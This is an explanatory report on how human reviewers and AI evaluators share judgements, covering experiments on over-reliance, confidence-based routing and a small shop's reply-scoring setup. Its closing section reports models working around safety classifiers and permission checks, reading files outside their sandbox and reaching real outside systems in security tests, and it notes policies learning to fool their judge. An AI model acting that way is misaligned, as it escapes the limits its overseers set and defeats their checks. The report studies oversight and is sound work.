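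To find out why the label mattered, the researchers asked the teachers to rate the grader's intentions, ability, fairness and responsibility, and how well they understood its reasoning. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable. For harsh marks, they attributed 73 percent of the effect to perceived ability and 47 percent to perceived responsibility. They calculated each share separately, so the two overlap. For lenient marks, all five ratings worked in the other direction. Teachers thought less of the AI and corrected it more as a result.

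The explanation for harsh marks is not very convincing. Goulas and colleagues say the AI label made the grader seem more able, but this contradicts their report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both cases, though by a smaller margin when the mark was harsh. The teachers also gave their ratings after marking, and may have chosen them to fit their marks.

The teachers did not say they trusted AI graders, either. On a scale from −5 to 5, they averaged 0.03 on whether an AI can grade fairly, −1.03 on whether they would let one grade, and −1.33 on whether this was ethically acceptable. Most of those who wrote reservations worried that an AI would overlook a student's circumstances, such as illness or learning difficulties. A manager who says she distrusts the judge may therefore still defer to it. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate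 degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but the differences between groups are uncertain.

This evidence all comes from one survey vignette, in which each teacher marked one exercise. Every wrong mark was a 5, and every error was 3 points. The harsh mark always came with good work and the lenient one with poor work, so the contrast between them may partly reflect how teachers feel about strong and weak students. Teachers also seldom have a checklist when they mark real work. Without one, tired teachers might defer more, or they might rely on their own judgement.

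### Checking an AI's figures

Beck and colleagues studied a longer task with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, one at a time, with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted. The worker had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions themselves, which let them decide where the errors fell. They varied three things at random:

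- whether a worker who rejected a figure had to type in the right one
- whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong
- whether the most accurate tenth of workers would get a bonus of £0.75

They then measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

Workers who had to type in a replacement rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was about the same as that of the others (68 percent against 66 percent). The extra step seems to have made workers need more doubt before rejecting a figure, much as advice to send does in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, without making them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. Whether that does harm depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. It would at the furniture shop, where a bad draft costs nine times as much as a needless delay.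 Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the ones it rejects.

Neither the bonus nor the accuracy of the first three suggestions had a clear effect. The second result is surprising because earlier research had found that people rely more on a system when they see its strengths before its weaknesses. But the workers had to spot the early errors themselves, and some may not have realised how poor the AI's first suggestions were.

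Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week earlier, 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey about AI. Those with less favourable views missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Suspicion helped because four of the seven suggestions were wrong. If the AI had been right 95 percent of the time, the same suspicion might have done more harm through false alarms than good through errors caught.

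Every worker saw suggestions, so nobody knows how many of the missed errors were caused by over-reliance on them. Some workers might have misread the same tables without suggestions.

### When research makes people more confident

Teachers and online workers spend only a minute or so on each case. A reviewer with more time might do better, especially if she can look things up. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias*, as part of research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Participants in two studies answered difficult two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. A language model helped them, and they knew it was right most of the time but not always. Its own answers were right 75 percent of the time.

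In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each while chatting with GPT-3.5. Half of them first read arguments that a model had written for both answers. Participants got 71 percent of the questions right, which is less than they would have scored by accepting the model's answer every time. Reading both arguments didn't clearly improve overall accuracy. It did help on the questions the model got wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

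The second study gave people much better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of questions, written by the model, to guide their research. Those with the list got 73 percent right, and those without it got 74 percent. The list may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40 percent of its questions were likely to help.

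The research made people more confident in the model's answer even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and someone who verifies three of them may conclude that the rest is right. A support manager could check the customer's name, the product and the order date, then approve a false statement about the refund. Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, though on hard questions even an unbiased person might find misleading evidence.

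Ten more people did the research without any AI. They also got 73 percent right, but their results varied far more. Two of them got 90 and 88 percent, more than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two others got only 50 and 58 percent. Perhaps seeing the answers brings both strong and weak researchers closer to the model's accuracy, but ten people are too few to establish that.

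In an earlier, more encouraging study, Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people who chatted with a model answered questions better than people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, participants were less likely to be right if they had sent the model more than one message. This suggests a simple strategy of answering the question yourself if you know the answer and otherwise accepting the model's answer. A person and a model can do better together this way than either would alone, without anyone detecting an error, because each can answer questions that the other can't.

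The reanalysis doesn't prove this. Hard questions probably lead to longer conversations, which would produce the same pattern, and the pattern didn't appear on a reading comprehension task. If the explanation is right, though, people will contribute less as models learn more facts. The support manager's contribution may last longer, because a model can't learn from general training that this shop doesn't collect wardrobes, so someone would have to tell it.

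### Good advice that people reject

Participants in the first of Recchia and colleagues' studies also made the opposite mistake, rejecting answers the model had got right. The model was wrong in 192 cases, and participants got 72 of these right. It was right in the other 576, and the overall accuracy implies that participants failed to reach the right answer in about 100 of them. They were much more likely to go wrong when the model was wrong, but the model was right three times as often, so the right answers they rejected outnumbered the errors they corrected.

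Participants also contributed little to some of the 72 successes. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers asked it directly. In 40 others, the participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. These 40 are the best evidence in the study that ordinary people can catch a model's errors by questioning it. The method would work less well on a model that was consistently wrong.

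Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* describes another experiment in which people's changes made predictions worse. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova had 292 university students predict other people's scores in a mathematics test, with advice from either a statistical model or other people. The two sources gave almost identical estimates. Students were more willing to take the model's advice when they could adjust it, but their adjustments reduced its accuracy. They were also less likely to adjust advice with a large error than advice with a small one, whereas a safeguard should correct large errors more often.

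A reviewer who sometimes overrules correct verdicts can make the final verdicts less accurate when the judge is already very accurate. Suppose the judge is right about 95 of every 100 drafts and the manager catches half of its five errors. If she wrongly overturns more than about 2.6 percent of its correct verdicts, she adds more errors than she removes. Her review may still be worthwhile if a missed error does much more harm than a needless rejection, as it does at the shop.

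Recchia and colleagues also summarise a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two did alone, although the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. The combination usually beat both when the humans were better than the AI, but adding a human usually made the results worse when the AI was better.

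### Which mistake people make

That pattern suggests that a reviewer's ability to recognise a right answer matters a great deal. Beck and colleagues' workers caught 82 percent of errors where a figure had a wrong digit, and about 77 percent where it came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent when they had to apply the reporting rules to see the problem. One correct figure, for the company BlackBerry, also required specialist knowledge, and only 21 percent of workers handled it correctly. Poor understanding of the rules thus led the same people to accept wrong figures and reject a right one. If they had trusted the AI more, they would have been less likely to reject the right figure but more likely to accept the wrong ones.

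When the reviewer does know enough, she is more likely to over-rely on the AI if rejecting its suggestion brings extra work or blame, and more likely to reject good advice if she is suspicious of the AI. The direction of the judge's error may matter too, if Goulas and colleagues' result holds up elsewhere. The shop's owner might then expect her manager to question a surprisingly high score more readily than a surprisingly low one, which would help, because the judge mostly errs by being too generous. But she shouldn't count on this, because grading a student's work is quite different from scoring a customer email.

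The owner can check her existing records for both mistakes. If the blind audit often shows that the manager's approvals were wrong, the manager is probably deferring too much. If the audit often supports verdicts the manager overturned, the manager is objecting too much. If both happen, the manager may need better information more than a different attitude.

### Warnings, training and accountability

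Warnings can reduce over-reliance, at least on simple tasks. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had 175 students classify fictional tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong about all ten samples of one kind.

| What students read about the AI beforehand | Errors on samples where the AI was wrong |
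|---|---|
| 20 percent of its recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| 80 percent of its recommendations are correct | 20% |
| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% |

These errors were over-reliance. When the students later worked without the AI, they misclassified only 3 to 5 percent of equally mixed samples on which it had never misled them. The warning didn't make them reject good advice, since the three groups did equally well where the AI was right. The difference between the first and last groups was clear only in the second half of the assisted task, as students without any information followed the AI more and more. The two ways of stating the same fact didn't differ significantly in their effect.

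Students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy followed its wrong advice, but later estimated its error rate at 22 percent, close to the true 17 percent. This suggests that ignorance wasn't the main problem. Perhaps the warning worked by prompting people to act on doubts they would have had anyway. In a second experiment, with 198 people, a general statement that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes cut errors on the misleading samples from about 30 to 17 percent. In a third experiment, people who had read the warning still made more errors than people who worked without the AI. All the students could check a sample by looking at it, and a warning is likely to help less when checking means opening the payments system.

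There is less evidence about training. According to its title, a preprint by Puppart and Aru found that a short course in AI literacy did not reduce over-reliance. The preprint is listed in *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a teaching module based on Goulas and colleagues' experiment. Training in the subject matter might help more, since many of Beck and colleagues' workers had trouble with the reporting rules.

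Paying for accuracy has had little effect so far. A small bonus made no clear difference to Beck and colleagues' workers. In the second wave of Recchia and colleagues' longer study, participants earned $15 for each correct answer, and research still made them more confident in the model's wrong answers. The guidance had put people at a disadvantage in the first wave but did not in the second, though the researchers had changed the instructions as well as the pay.

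None of these experiments made reviewers answer for particular decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess's model suggests that the effect would depend on which decisions they had to answer for. If the owner asks for an explanation only when the manager has overruled the judge, she makes overruling more burdensome and encourages deference. She would do better to ask equally often about bad drafts the manager approved on the judge's advice and mistakes the manager made by overruling the judge.

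## Dividing cases between evaluator and human, and choosing what the human sees

A manager who reviews every scored reply will let some wrong scores stand and overturn some right ones. The owner can avoid some of these errors by letting the judge settle most replies alone and sending the manager only those on which she is likely to do better than the judge. The owner then has to decide which replies to send and what to show the manager with them.

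### Routing by confidence

Routing usually relies on the evaluator's own confidence.

1. The judge gives a verdict on each reply and a confidence, such as 90 percent.
2. The owner sets a threshold, such as 70 percent.
3. Verdicts above the threshold stand. A person decides the remaining cases, and her decision replaces the judge's.

Only the routed cases change hands, so overall accuracy changes by

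share of cases routed × (human accuracy on them − judge's accuracy on them)

Suppose the judge is right about 82 percent of replies and the manager, reading quickly and without seeing a score, is right about 78 percent. The owner sends the manager the 20 percent of replies on which the judge is least confident.

| | Judge's accuracy on the routed fifth | Manager's accuracy on it | Change in overall accuracy |
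|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence marks the judge's errors, and the manager mostly errs elsewhere | 60% | 72% | +2.4 points |
| Confidence has nothing to do with the judge's errors | 82% | 78% | −0.8 points |
| Low confidence marks the judge's errors, but the manager finds the same replies hard | 60% | 55% | −1.0 point |

Routing some cases to the manager can therefore help even when the judge is better overall, but only if the judge's confidence indicates how likely it is to be right and the manager makes different errors.

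Routing by confidence requires errors to be more common where the judge's confidence is lower. People usually state this requirement as calibration, but a judge that is right 82 percent of the time and reports 82 percent confidence in every verdict is perfectly calibrated and useless for routing. If a judge overstates every confidence by ten points, it is badly calibrated, but the owner can still route by raising the threshold. Calibration is still valuable because it lets the owner estimate the judge's accuracy on the routed replies before anyone has labelled them.

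### A test on 1,918 sentences

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested routing at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers the company's chatbot gave to users. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority view served as the gold label.

The evaluator was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, now several generations old. The researchers trained it to split a sentence into claims, search the web, pick out quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 24 of 33 usable runs gave the verdict "accurate", the confidence would be 73 percent.

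A pool of 475 online workers checked the same sentences without AI, usually five or six per sentence. Individually, they were right 75.1 percent of the time.

| Who decides | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Majority of the online workers | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with low-confidence sentences routed to workers | 89.3% |
| The same, with the AI's evidence shown to the workers | 91.3% |

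The threshold was 62 percent, which sent 280 sentences to people. On those sentences the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and the majority of workers 71.3 percent. The gain is therefore

280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 0.146 × 10.8 ≈ 1.6 points

which accounts for the rise from 87.7 to 89.3 percent, or about 30 more correct sentences. When a later group of workers also saw the AI's evidence, their majority was right on 84.5 percent of the routed sentences. That makes the gain about 3.5 points and, apart from rounding, gives the 91.3 percent.

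Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which slightly inflates the result, although other thresholds also beat the AI alone. The last increase, from 89.3 to 91.3 percent, is a less reliable measure of the effect of evidence, because some of the later workers had already practised the task. Both gains also depend on pooling several people's votes. In another round, a single worker without help was right on 67.3 percent of the routed sentences, which would make the gain only 1 point. The furniture shop has one manager, so the smaller gain is probably a better estimate of what it would see.

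Routing also gives the human more reason to keep checking, a benefit the accuracy figures don't measure. A manager may reasonably stop checking when only 2 percent of her drafts are wrong. The AI was wrong on about 40 percent of the routed sentences, and at that error rate checking is nearly always worth the effort.

### What to show beside a routed case

The AI had produced search results, quotations, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence figure for each sentence. The researchers compared ten separate groups of workers, one without help and nine that saw different parts of this output. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 routed sentences for four of the groups.

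| What the workers saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All routed sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71% | 62% | 67% |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% | 73% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 70% |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | no clear change | no clear change | 65% |

(The 45 percent follows from the other two figures in its row.)

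Workers who saw everything except the confidence figure did best when the AI was right but badly when it was wrong, which offset most of the benefit. Jain and colleagues found over-reliance whenever the verdict came with reasoning or a confidence figure, but no clear over-reliance when workers saw the verdict alone.

Showing search results with selected quotations was the only form of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. This is probably partly because a quotation can still be true and relevant when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The worker also has to reach her own conclusion, since the screen doesn't offer one. But this was the only clear success among nine forms of help, and the p-value for the overall improvement was 0.023, so the result needs to be replicated. Search results alone made no clear difference.

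Showing workers two opposed arguments neither helped nor hurt. This is weak evidence against debate as a form of assistance, because nobody had trained the model to argue both sides. The workers also had twice as much text to read as in any other condition, and many may have skipped it.

A bonus for accuracy did not reduce over-reliance among workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. The bonus let some workers double their hourly pay if they got at least 80 percent of their ratings right. Among workers without assistance, it raised accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong from 61 to 67 percent, so they did try harder.

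### Help that stops helping

The researchers later repeated the task with the same pool of workers, many of whom had become much better at it. On the routed sentences, individual accuracy without help rose from 67.3 to 74.1 percent. Quotations no longer made a clear difference. Workers who saw the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, did significantly worse than those without help, at 70.0 percent.

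Routing still worked, reaching 90.3 percent with practised workers who saw nothing from the AI and 90.5 percent with those who saw the quotations. Practice may therefore give people most of the benefit that evidence gave them in the earlier rounds.

For the shop, this suggests showing the manager the payment record and the order history beside a routed draft, without the judge's 7 out of 10 or its reasons. The owner should test the arrangement again after a few months, because a new manager might need the judge to pick out the order history, while an experienced one might know where to look and lose time reading the judge's selection.

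### Predicting how people will use a score

Few principals can run ten conditions every time they change an evaluator. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) gives a method that needs only one curve.

Suppose an AI gives a calibrated probability x that a statement is true. If the AI decides, it picks the more likely answer and is right with probability max{x, 1 − x}. At x = 0.8, it answers "true" and is right 80 percent of the time. Let V(x) be the accuracy of people who decide after seeing x. The rule automates a case when V(x) is below max{x, 1 − x} and otherwise gives it to a person.

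Someone who combined x perfectly with her own knowledge would have an accuracy of at least max{x, 1 − x}, because she could always copy the AI. So if accuracy is all that matters, the only reason to automate is that people make mistakes in using the AI's figure.

In the first stage of their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues estimated V from 1,501 online participants. Each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, with a calibrated probability from GPT-4o beside each one and a link to a web search. These are some points on the curve:

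| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy if the AI decides | Accuracy if a person decides after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI between about 0.33 and 0.69, and worse outside that range. The best policy was to automate everything outside it.

The shape of the curve V also determines how much to tell people about the routed cases. Suppose two statements have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The system's owner can disclose each figure or say "about 0.5" for both. If V curves upwards, the average of V(0.4) and V(0.6) is higher than V(0.5), so disclosing the exact figures is better. The estimated curve was consistent with this upward shape.

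When participants saw the AI's figures, the time they spent, how often they clicked the search link and how often they used outside sources each fell by only 9 to 11 percent. The quality of their own information hardly changed. If confident figures had made people stop making an effort, vaguer ones might have been better, as in the model by Athey and colleagues.

### Testing the predictions

The method assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability people see, not on how the message is worded or which other cases the AI handles. To test this, the researchers used the first-stage curve to predict the results of five policies, then tried all five on new participants.

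| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases, show the figure on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automate confident cases, show no individual figures on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the figure | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

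Every prediction was accurate to within 1.6 points, which is impressive because only the third policy had been tested in the first stage. The largest error was for people working without AI, who did better than predicted. This is probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also somewhat easier for people, a correlation the method ignores.

GPT-4o alone would have scored 73.3 percent, so routing without showing people the AI's figure for each statement added 1.4 points. Showing the figure on routed statements added only 0.2 more, which could be due to chance. This fits Google DeepMind's results, given what people saw. The figure on a routed statement is usually near one half, so it gives them little information, whereas they can learn something new from a quotation.

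When the AI was confident, people who could see its score still did worse than it did, mostly because they trusted their own judgment too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 percent were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight people gave to the AI would have added 0.1. A reviewer who overrules an accurate score may therefore be overconfident rather than distrustful of the AI.

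### When the evaluator improves

The same curve can predict what happens with a better AI, since only the distribution of x changes. Agarwal and colleagues made this prediction for GPT-5.6 Sol, a mid-2026 frontier model, with access to web search.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Best routing policy | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| People see the figure and decide everything | 74.1% | 83.0% |
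| Share of cases routed to people under the best policy | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With the newer model, people would still decide about one statement in seven, but they would add almost nothing to accuracy. Most of the statements they receive are near the edge of the range where they have any advantage. Letting people make every final decision was slightly more accurate than GPT-4o, but with the newer model it would lower accuracy by more than three points.

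These are calculations, not a new experiment, and they assume that people would respond to the newer model's figures as they did in 2024. The researchers also examined 20 cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the official label and found that 12 of the labels were wrong or ambiguous. If those cases are typical, the model's real error rate is closer to 5 percent than 14 percent, and humans have even less room to improve on it.

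The result applies to statements that anyone can look up. The shop's manager knows things about policies and customers that can't be found by a web search, so her curve could stay above the judge's for longer. The owner can estimate her curve from a few hundred drafts by recording the judge's calibrated probability for each one, showing it to the manager, and comparing her decisions with careful gold labels.

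### Radiologists and double counting

Professionals might make better use of an AI's predictions than online workers do. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 227 radiologists, who assessed chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI was a 2019 image classifier that had no access to the histories. The gold label was the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

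The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the participants. Seeing its predictions narrowed the gap between their estimates and the AI's by about 18 percent but didn't improve their average accuracy. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the participants' average error by 4 percent.

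Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Giving it too little weight would only have reduced the benefit, since a radiologist would still have adjusted her judgment in the right direction, but ignoring the overlap can lead her to adjust it in the wrong direction.

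For example, suppose 10 percent of patients have a condition, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist notices a faint shadow that multiplies the odds by six, to 6 to 9, which is a probability of 40 percent. The AI has noticed only the same shadow, so it also reports 40 percent. She has learned nothing new and should stay at 40. If she treats the AI's report as fresh evidence, she multiplies the odds by six again and arrives at 80 percent. Even if she gave the AI as little weight as the radiologists actually did, she would end up just above 50 percent, which could be enough to change her decision.

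The researchers conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI's prediction or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the prediction. They calculate that showing radiologists the prediction would be best for many more cases if they combined the information correctly. Bonuses for accuracy made no clear difference to the results.

The shop's manager could easily count the same evidence twice. If she and the judge both find a draft convincing because it is fluent, the judge's score of 8 adds little to what she has already taken into account. Checking the draft against the payments system would give her new evidence.

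### Advice designed around the person who receives it

So far, the choice has been whether to show people the AI's best estimate. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, ask whether that estimate is the right thing to recommend. A recommendation matters only where it changes a decision. An algorithm should therefore aim to be right where people will follow it, even if that makes it wrong more often where they won't. It can also make no recommendation.

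The value of a recommendation algorithm can be divided into two parts. One is the result if people followed every recommendation and decided as usual when there was none. The other is the gain or loss from what people actually do, including when they reject recommendations. Developers usually optimise only the first part because they can calculate it from past cases.

In an online experiment, 1,083 people each decided whether to hire 25 fictional applicants. They knew the job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm received only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60 percent of the sales applicants and 40 percent of the communications applicants.

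| Algorithm | How it treats type E | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | no advice | 69.5% |
| Most accurate on all applicants | hire | 76.2% |
| Most accurate on sales and communications applicants only | don't hire | 81.6% |

At least half of type E applicants were good, so the most accurate advice was to hire them, but most of those outside engineering were bad. The second algorithm advised against hiring any type E applicant. This was wrong for the engineers, but participants usually ignored the advice in those cases because they knew that engineers were good. They followed it more often when they were unsure. Together, the participants and the second algorithm beat the 76 percent accuracy that the best algorithm could achieve alone.

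Two other algorithms gave no advice on some types. They scored 78.8 and 80.1 percent, although a perfectly rational person using the second would have made only one mistake in 25. Perhaps participants found the extra rule confusing, or made poor decisions without advice.

The shop might face a similar choice. Suppose the judge can't see order dates, and most drafts offering a refund are right because most concern recent orders. The most accurate advice is to send them all. Advice to hold them would be wrong more often but might be more useful, because the manager, who can see the dates, would still send the drafts about recent orders and would look harder at the old ones.

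This relies on the manager overruling the judge without hesitation, which fear of blame may prevent. Participants in the hiring game risked no blame, and they knew for certain which applicants were engineers. The game's designers also knew exactly what the participants knew. The owner would have to learn what the manager knows by finding where she goes wrong on drafts she judged alone.

### Two judgements kept apart

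If every case matters enough for a person to read it, the principal can have the person and the AI judge it separately. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) study a procedure that accepts the verdict if the two agree and asks a second person if they don't. They reanalysed ten existing datasets, on topics including skin cancer, deepfakes and news headlines, by pairing people who had worked without AI. They compared the results with those of people who had received the AI's advice.

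If the judge is right 82 percent of the time, each person 78 percent, and all their errors are independent, the final verdict is right with probability

0.82 × 0.78 + 0.18 × 0.78² + 0.82 × 0.22 × 0.78 ≈ 0.89

The terms cover the cases where the judge and the first person are both right, where only the judge is wrong, and where only the first person is wrong. A second person would have to read about 32 percent of the cases.

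Across the ten datasets, the procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, and it needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases. When the advice was correct but contradicted a person's own view, people adopted it only 34 percent of the time. A second person who hadn't seen the advice agreed with the AI in 71 percent of such cases.

The procedure did about 12 points worse when the AI was wrong. People who received wrong advice that contradicted their own correct view rejected it 80 percent of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's wrong verdict only 47 percent of the time. Cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too, so the errors are less independent than the formula assumes. Berger and colleagues still find a net gain because the AI was right in 77 percent of cases. A principal who employs reviewers mainly to catch the evaluator's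 rare, serious mistakes should give more weight to how the procedure performs when the AI is wrong.

It also needs a human verdict on every case, and the shop can't manually review four thousand emails a week. The owner could use it for a small group of replies, such as those that promise money.

### Confident errors

When cases are routed by confidence, people don't review the evaluator's confident errors. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the AI was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences. Routing sent about 111 of those errors to people and left about 125 unreviewed. After review by the workers who saw evidence, about 43 errors remained among the routed sentences, so roughly three quarters of all remaining errors were in sentences no person had reviewed. Even if the workers had made no mistakes, overall accuracy would have reached only 93.5 percent.

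Raising the threshold doesn't solve this if the aim is accuracy. The AI was right on about 92 percent of the sentences it kept, and giving those sentences to less accurate people would usually add more errors than it removed.

High confidence doesn't guarantee that a verdict is correct. Jain and colleagues measured confidence by how often repeated runs agreed, which shows how consistent a model is. If the shop's judge can't see the payments system, it might pass a false promise of a refund in all 50 runs, and its confidence would be 100 percent.

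Training on the judge's scores makes this worse. The policy can learn to write replies that the judge wrongly passes with high confidence, and those replies bypass the manager's queue. The owner might then take the shorter queue as a sign that the assistant has improved. The human audit sample is the main protection, because its replies are chosen without regard to the judge's confidence.

The owner can also route by expected harm. Reviewing a reply is worthwhile if

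(judge's chance of error − manager's chance of error) × cost of an error

is greater than the cost of the manager's time. Suppose her time costs $1 a reply.

| | Reply that promises a refund | Reply that thanks a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's chance of error | 4% | 40% |
| Manager's chance of error | 1% | 25% |
| Cost of an error | $200 | $3 |
| Expected saving from review | $6.00 | $0.45 |

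Routing by confidence would send the human reviewer the thank-you note and leave the refund to the judge, while routing by expected harm would do the opposite. Routing by expected harm still requires a reliable estimate of how often the judge is wrong about refunds, which has to come from checking payments rather than from the judge.

### Where human preference is the standard

Jain and colleagues argue that humans are by definition more accurate on the "slice" of cases that depend on human preferences. That is true only of the person whose preference counts. The support manager has no special authority on what the owner would want for the widower's bed, and an evaluator given the owner's past rulings might predict her answer better than the manager.

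Routing by accuracy works poorly when people's tastes differ, because it compares the evaluator and the human against a gold label. If the label is the majority opinion of several people, anyone with a minority taste counts as wrong. Suppose 70 percent of customers like a joke in an apology and 30 percent find it insulting. An evaluator that always predicts the majority view would score 100 percent on apologies with jokes, while customers chosen at random would average 70 percent. The accuracy rule would then send all these apologies to the evaluator, although nobody has decided that insulting 30 percent of customers is acceptable.

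Confidence doesn't identify these cases either. A judge that has processed thousands of ordinary return requests may report high confidence that the widower is too late, because the deadline passed two months ago. It may also be right about the policy. But the owner has to decide whether to make an exception, and the judge's confidence about the policy doesn't settle that.

A rule based on the kind of case would work better here. The shop could send the owner every request for an exception, every offer of money beyond what the policy requires, and every reply that earlier human labellers disagreed on. The email assistant can recognise most exception requests from the customer's words. It will miss some because the customer doesn't know she is asking for one.

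## Who decides once the score is in: laboratory practice and law

The shop owner can reserve requests like the widower's for herself because it is her shop and her money. AI developers make a similar choice on a much larger scale when they decide whether to release a new model. Automated evaluators supply much of the evidence, and the company that built the model decides what that evidence shows. European law covers a different case, in which a score affects a particular person, such as a loan applicant, and somebody is supposed to review it.

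### What people read before a release

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and what they concluded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. To assess whether the model behaves as intended, the company generated tens of thousands of test transcripts and used models to help review them, and experts read hundreds of the transcripts.

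Reviewers who read hundreds of transcripts will probably miss very rare behaviour. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs. If a behaviour occurs in 0.01 percent of outputs, a random sample of 500 has about a 5 percent chance of including it. Anthropic's experts chose transcripts in several ways, which probably helped, but for rare cases they still depend largely on what the automated evaluators flag.

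That makes it important to know what the evaluators miss. Anthropic kept the tooling and prompts of its tests separate from those it used in training, with marked exceptions, so good results are less likely to reflect practice on the test. But outside evaluators, not these tests, caught the recent incidents, including one in which versions of the model read files outside their sandbox (a closed test environment). Anthropic acknowledged this and said its automated audit had limited coverage of very long tasks and of scenarios with several agents. It now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low" instead of "very low" because of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

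People do more of the scoring for chemical and biological weapons, but they don't always agree. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. Some automated scores are no more reliable. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether models can design DNA that evades screening, partly because its grader may pass designs that wouldn't work and reject some that would.

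Anthropic also has to decide which scores count. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range associated with the company's threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to have reached its ceiling and the people being influenced were simulated. This seems fair, since a test that artificial can't prove either danger or safety, but Anthropic was deciding whether to count a warning about a model it wanted to release.

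Anthropic makes the final decision on its launches, with input from outside testers. Its leaders have formal authority over each release, but their real authority depends on how much they know beyond the scores.

### Claude as a reviewer of Claude

Anthropic has also used Claude to look for Claude's own misconduct. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which its models gained access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

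Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched for these incidents. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

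Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but small check on the reviewer. A reviewer that catches only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. One outside partner had built all the tests, so the incidents were similar, and Claude might be worse at recognising other kinds. Anthropic could learn more by planting a few hundred altered transcripts, as the shop owner does with drafts.

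The system card also includes Claude's review of the alignment assessment. A model may well notice gaps that tired people overlook. But if it shares the new model's blind spots, its approval adds little independent evidence.

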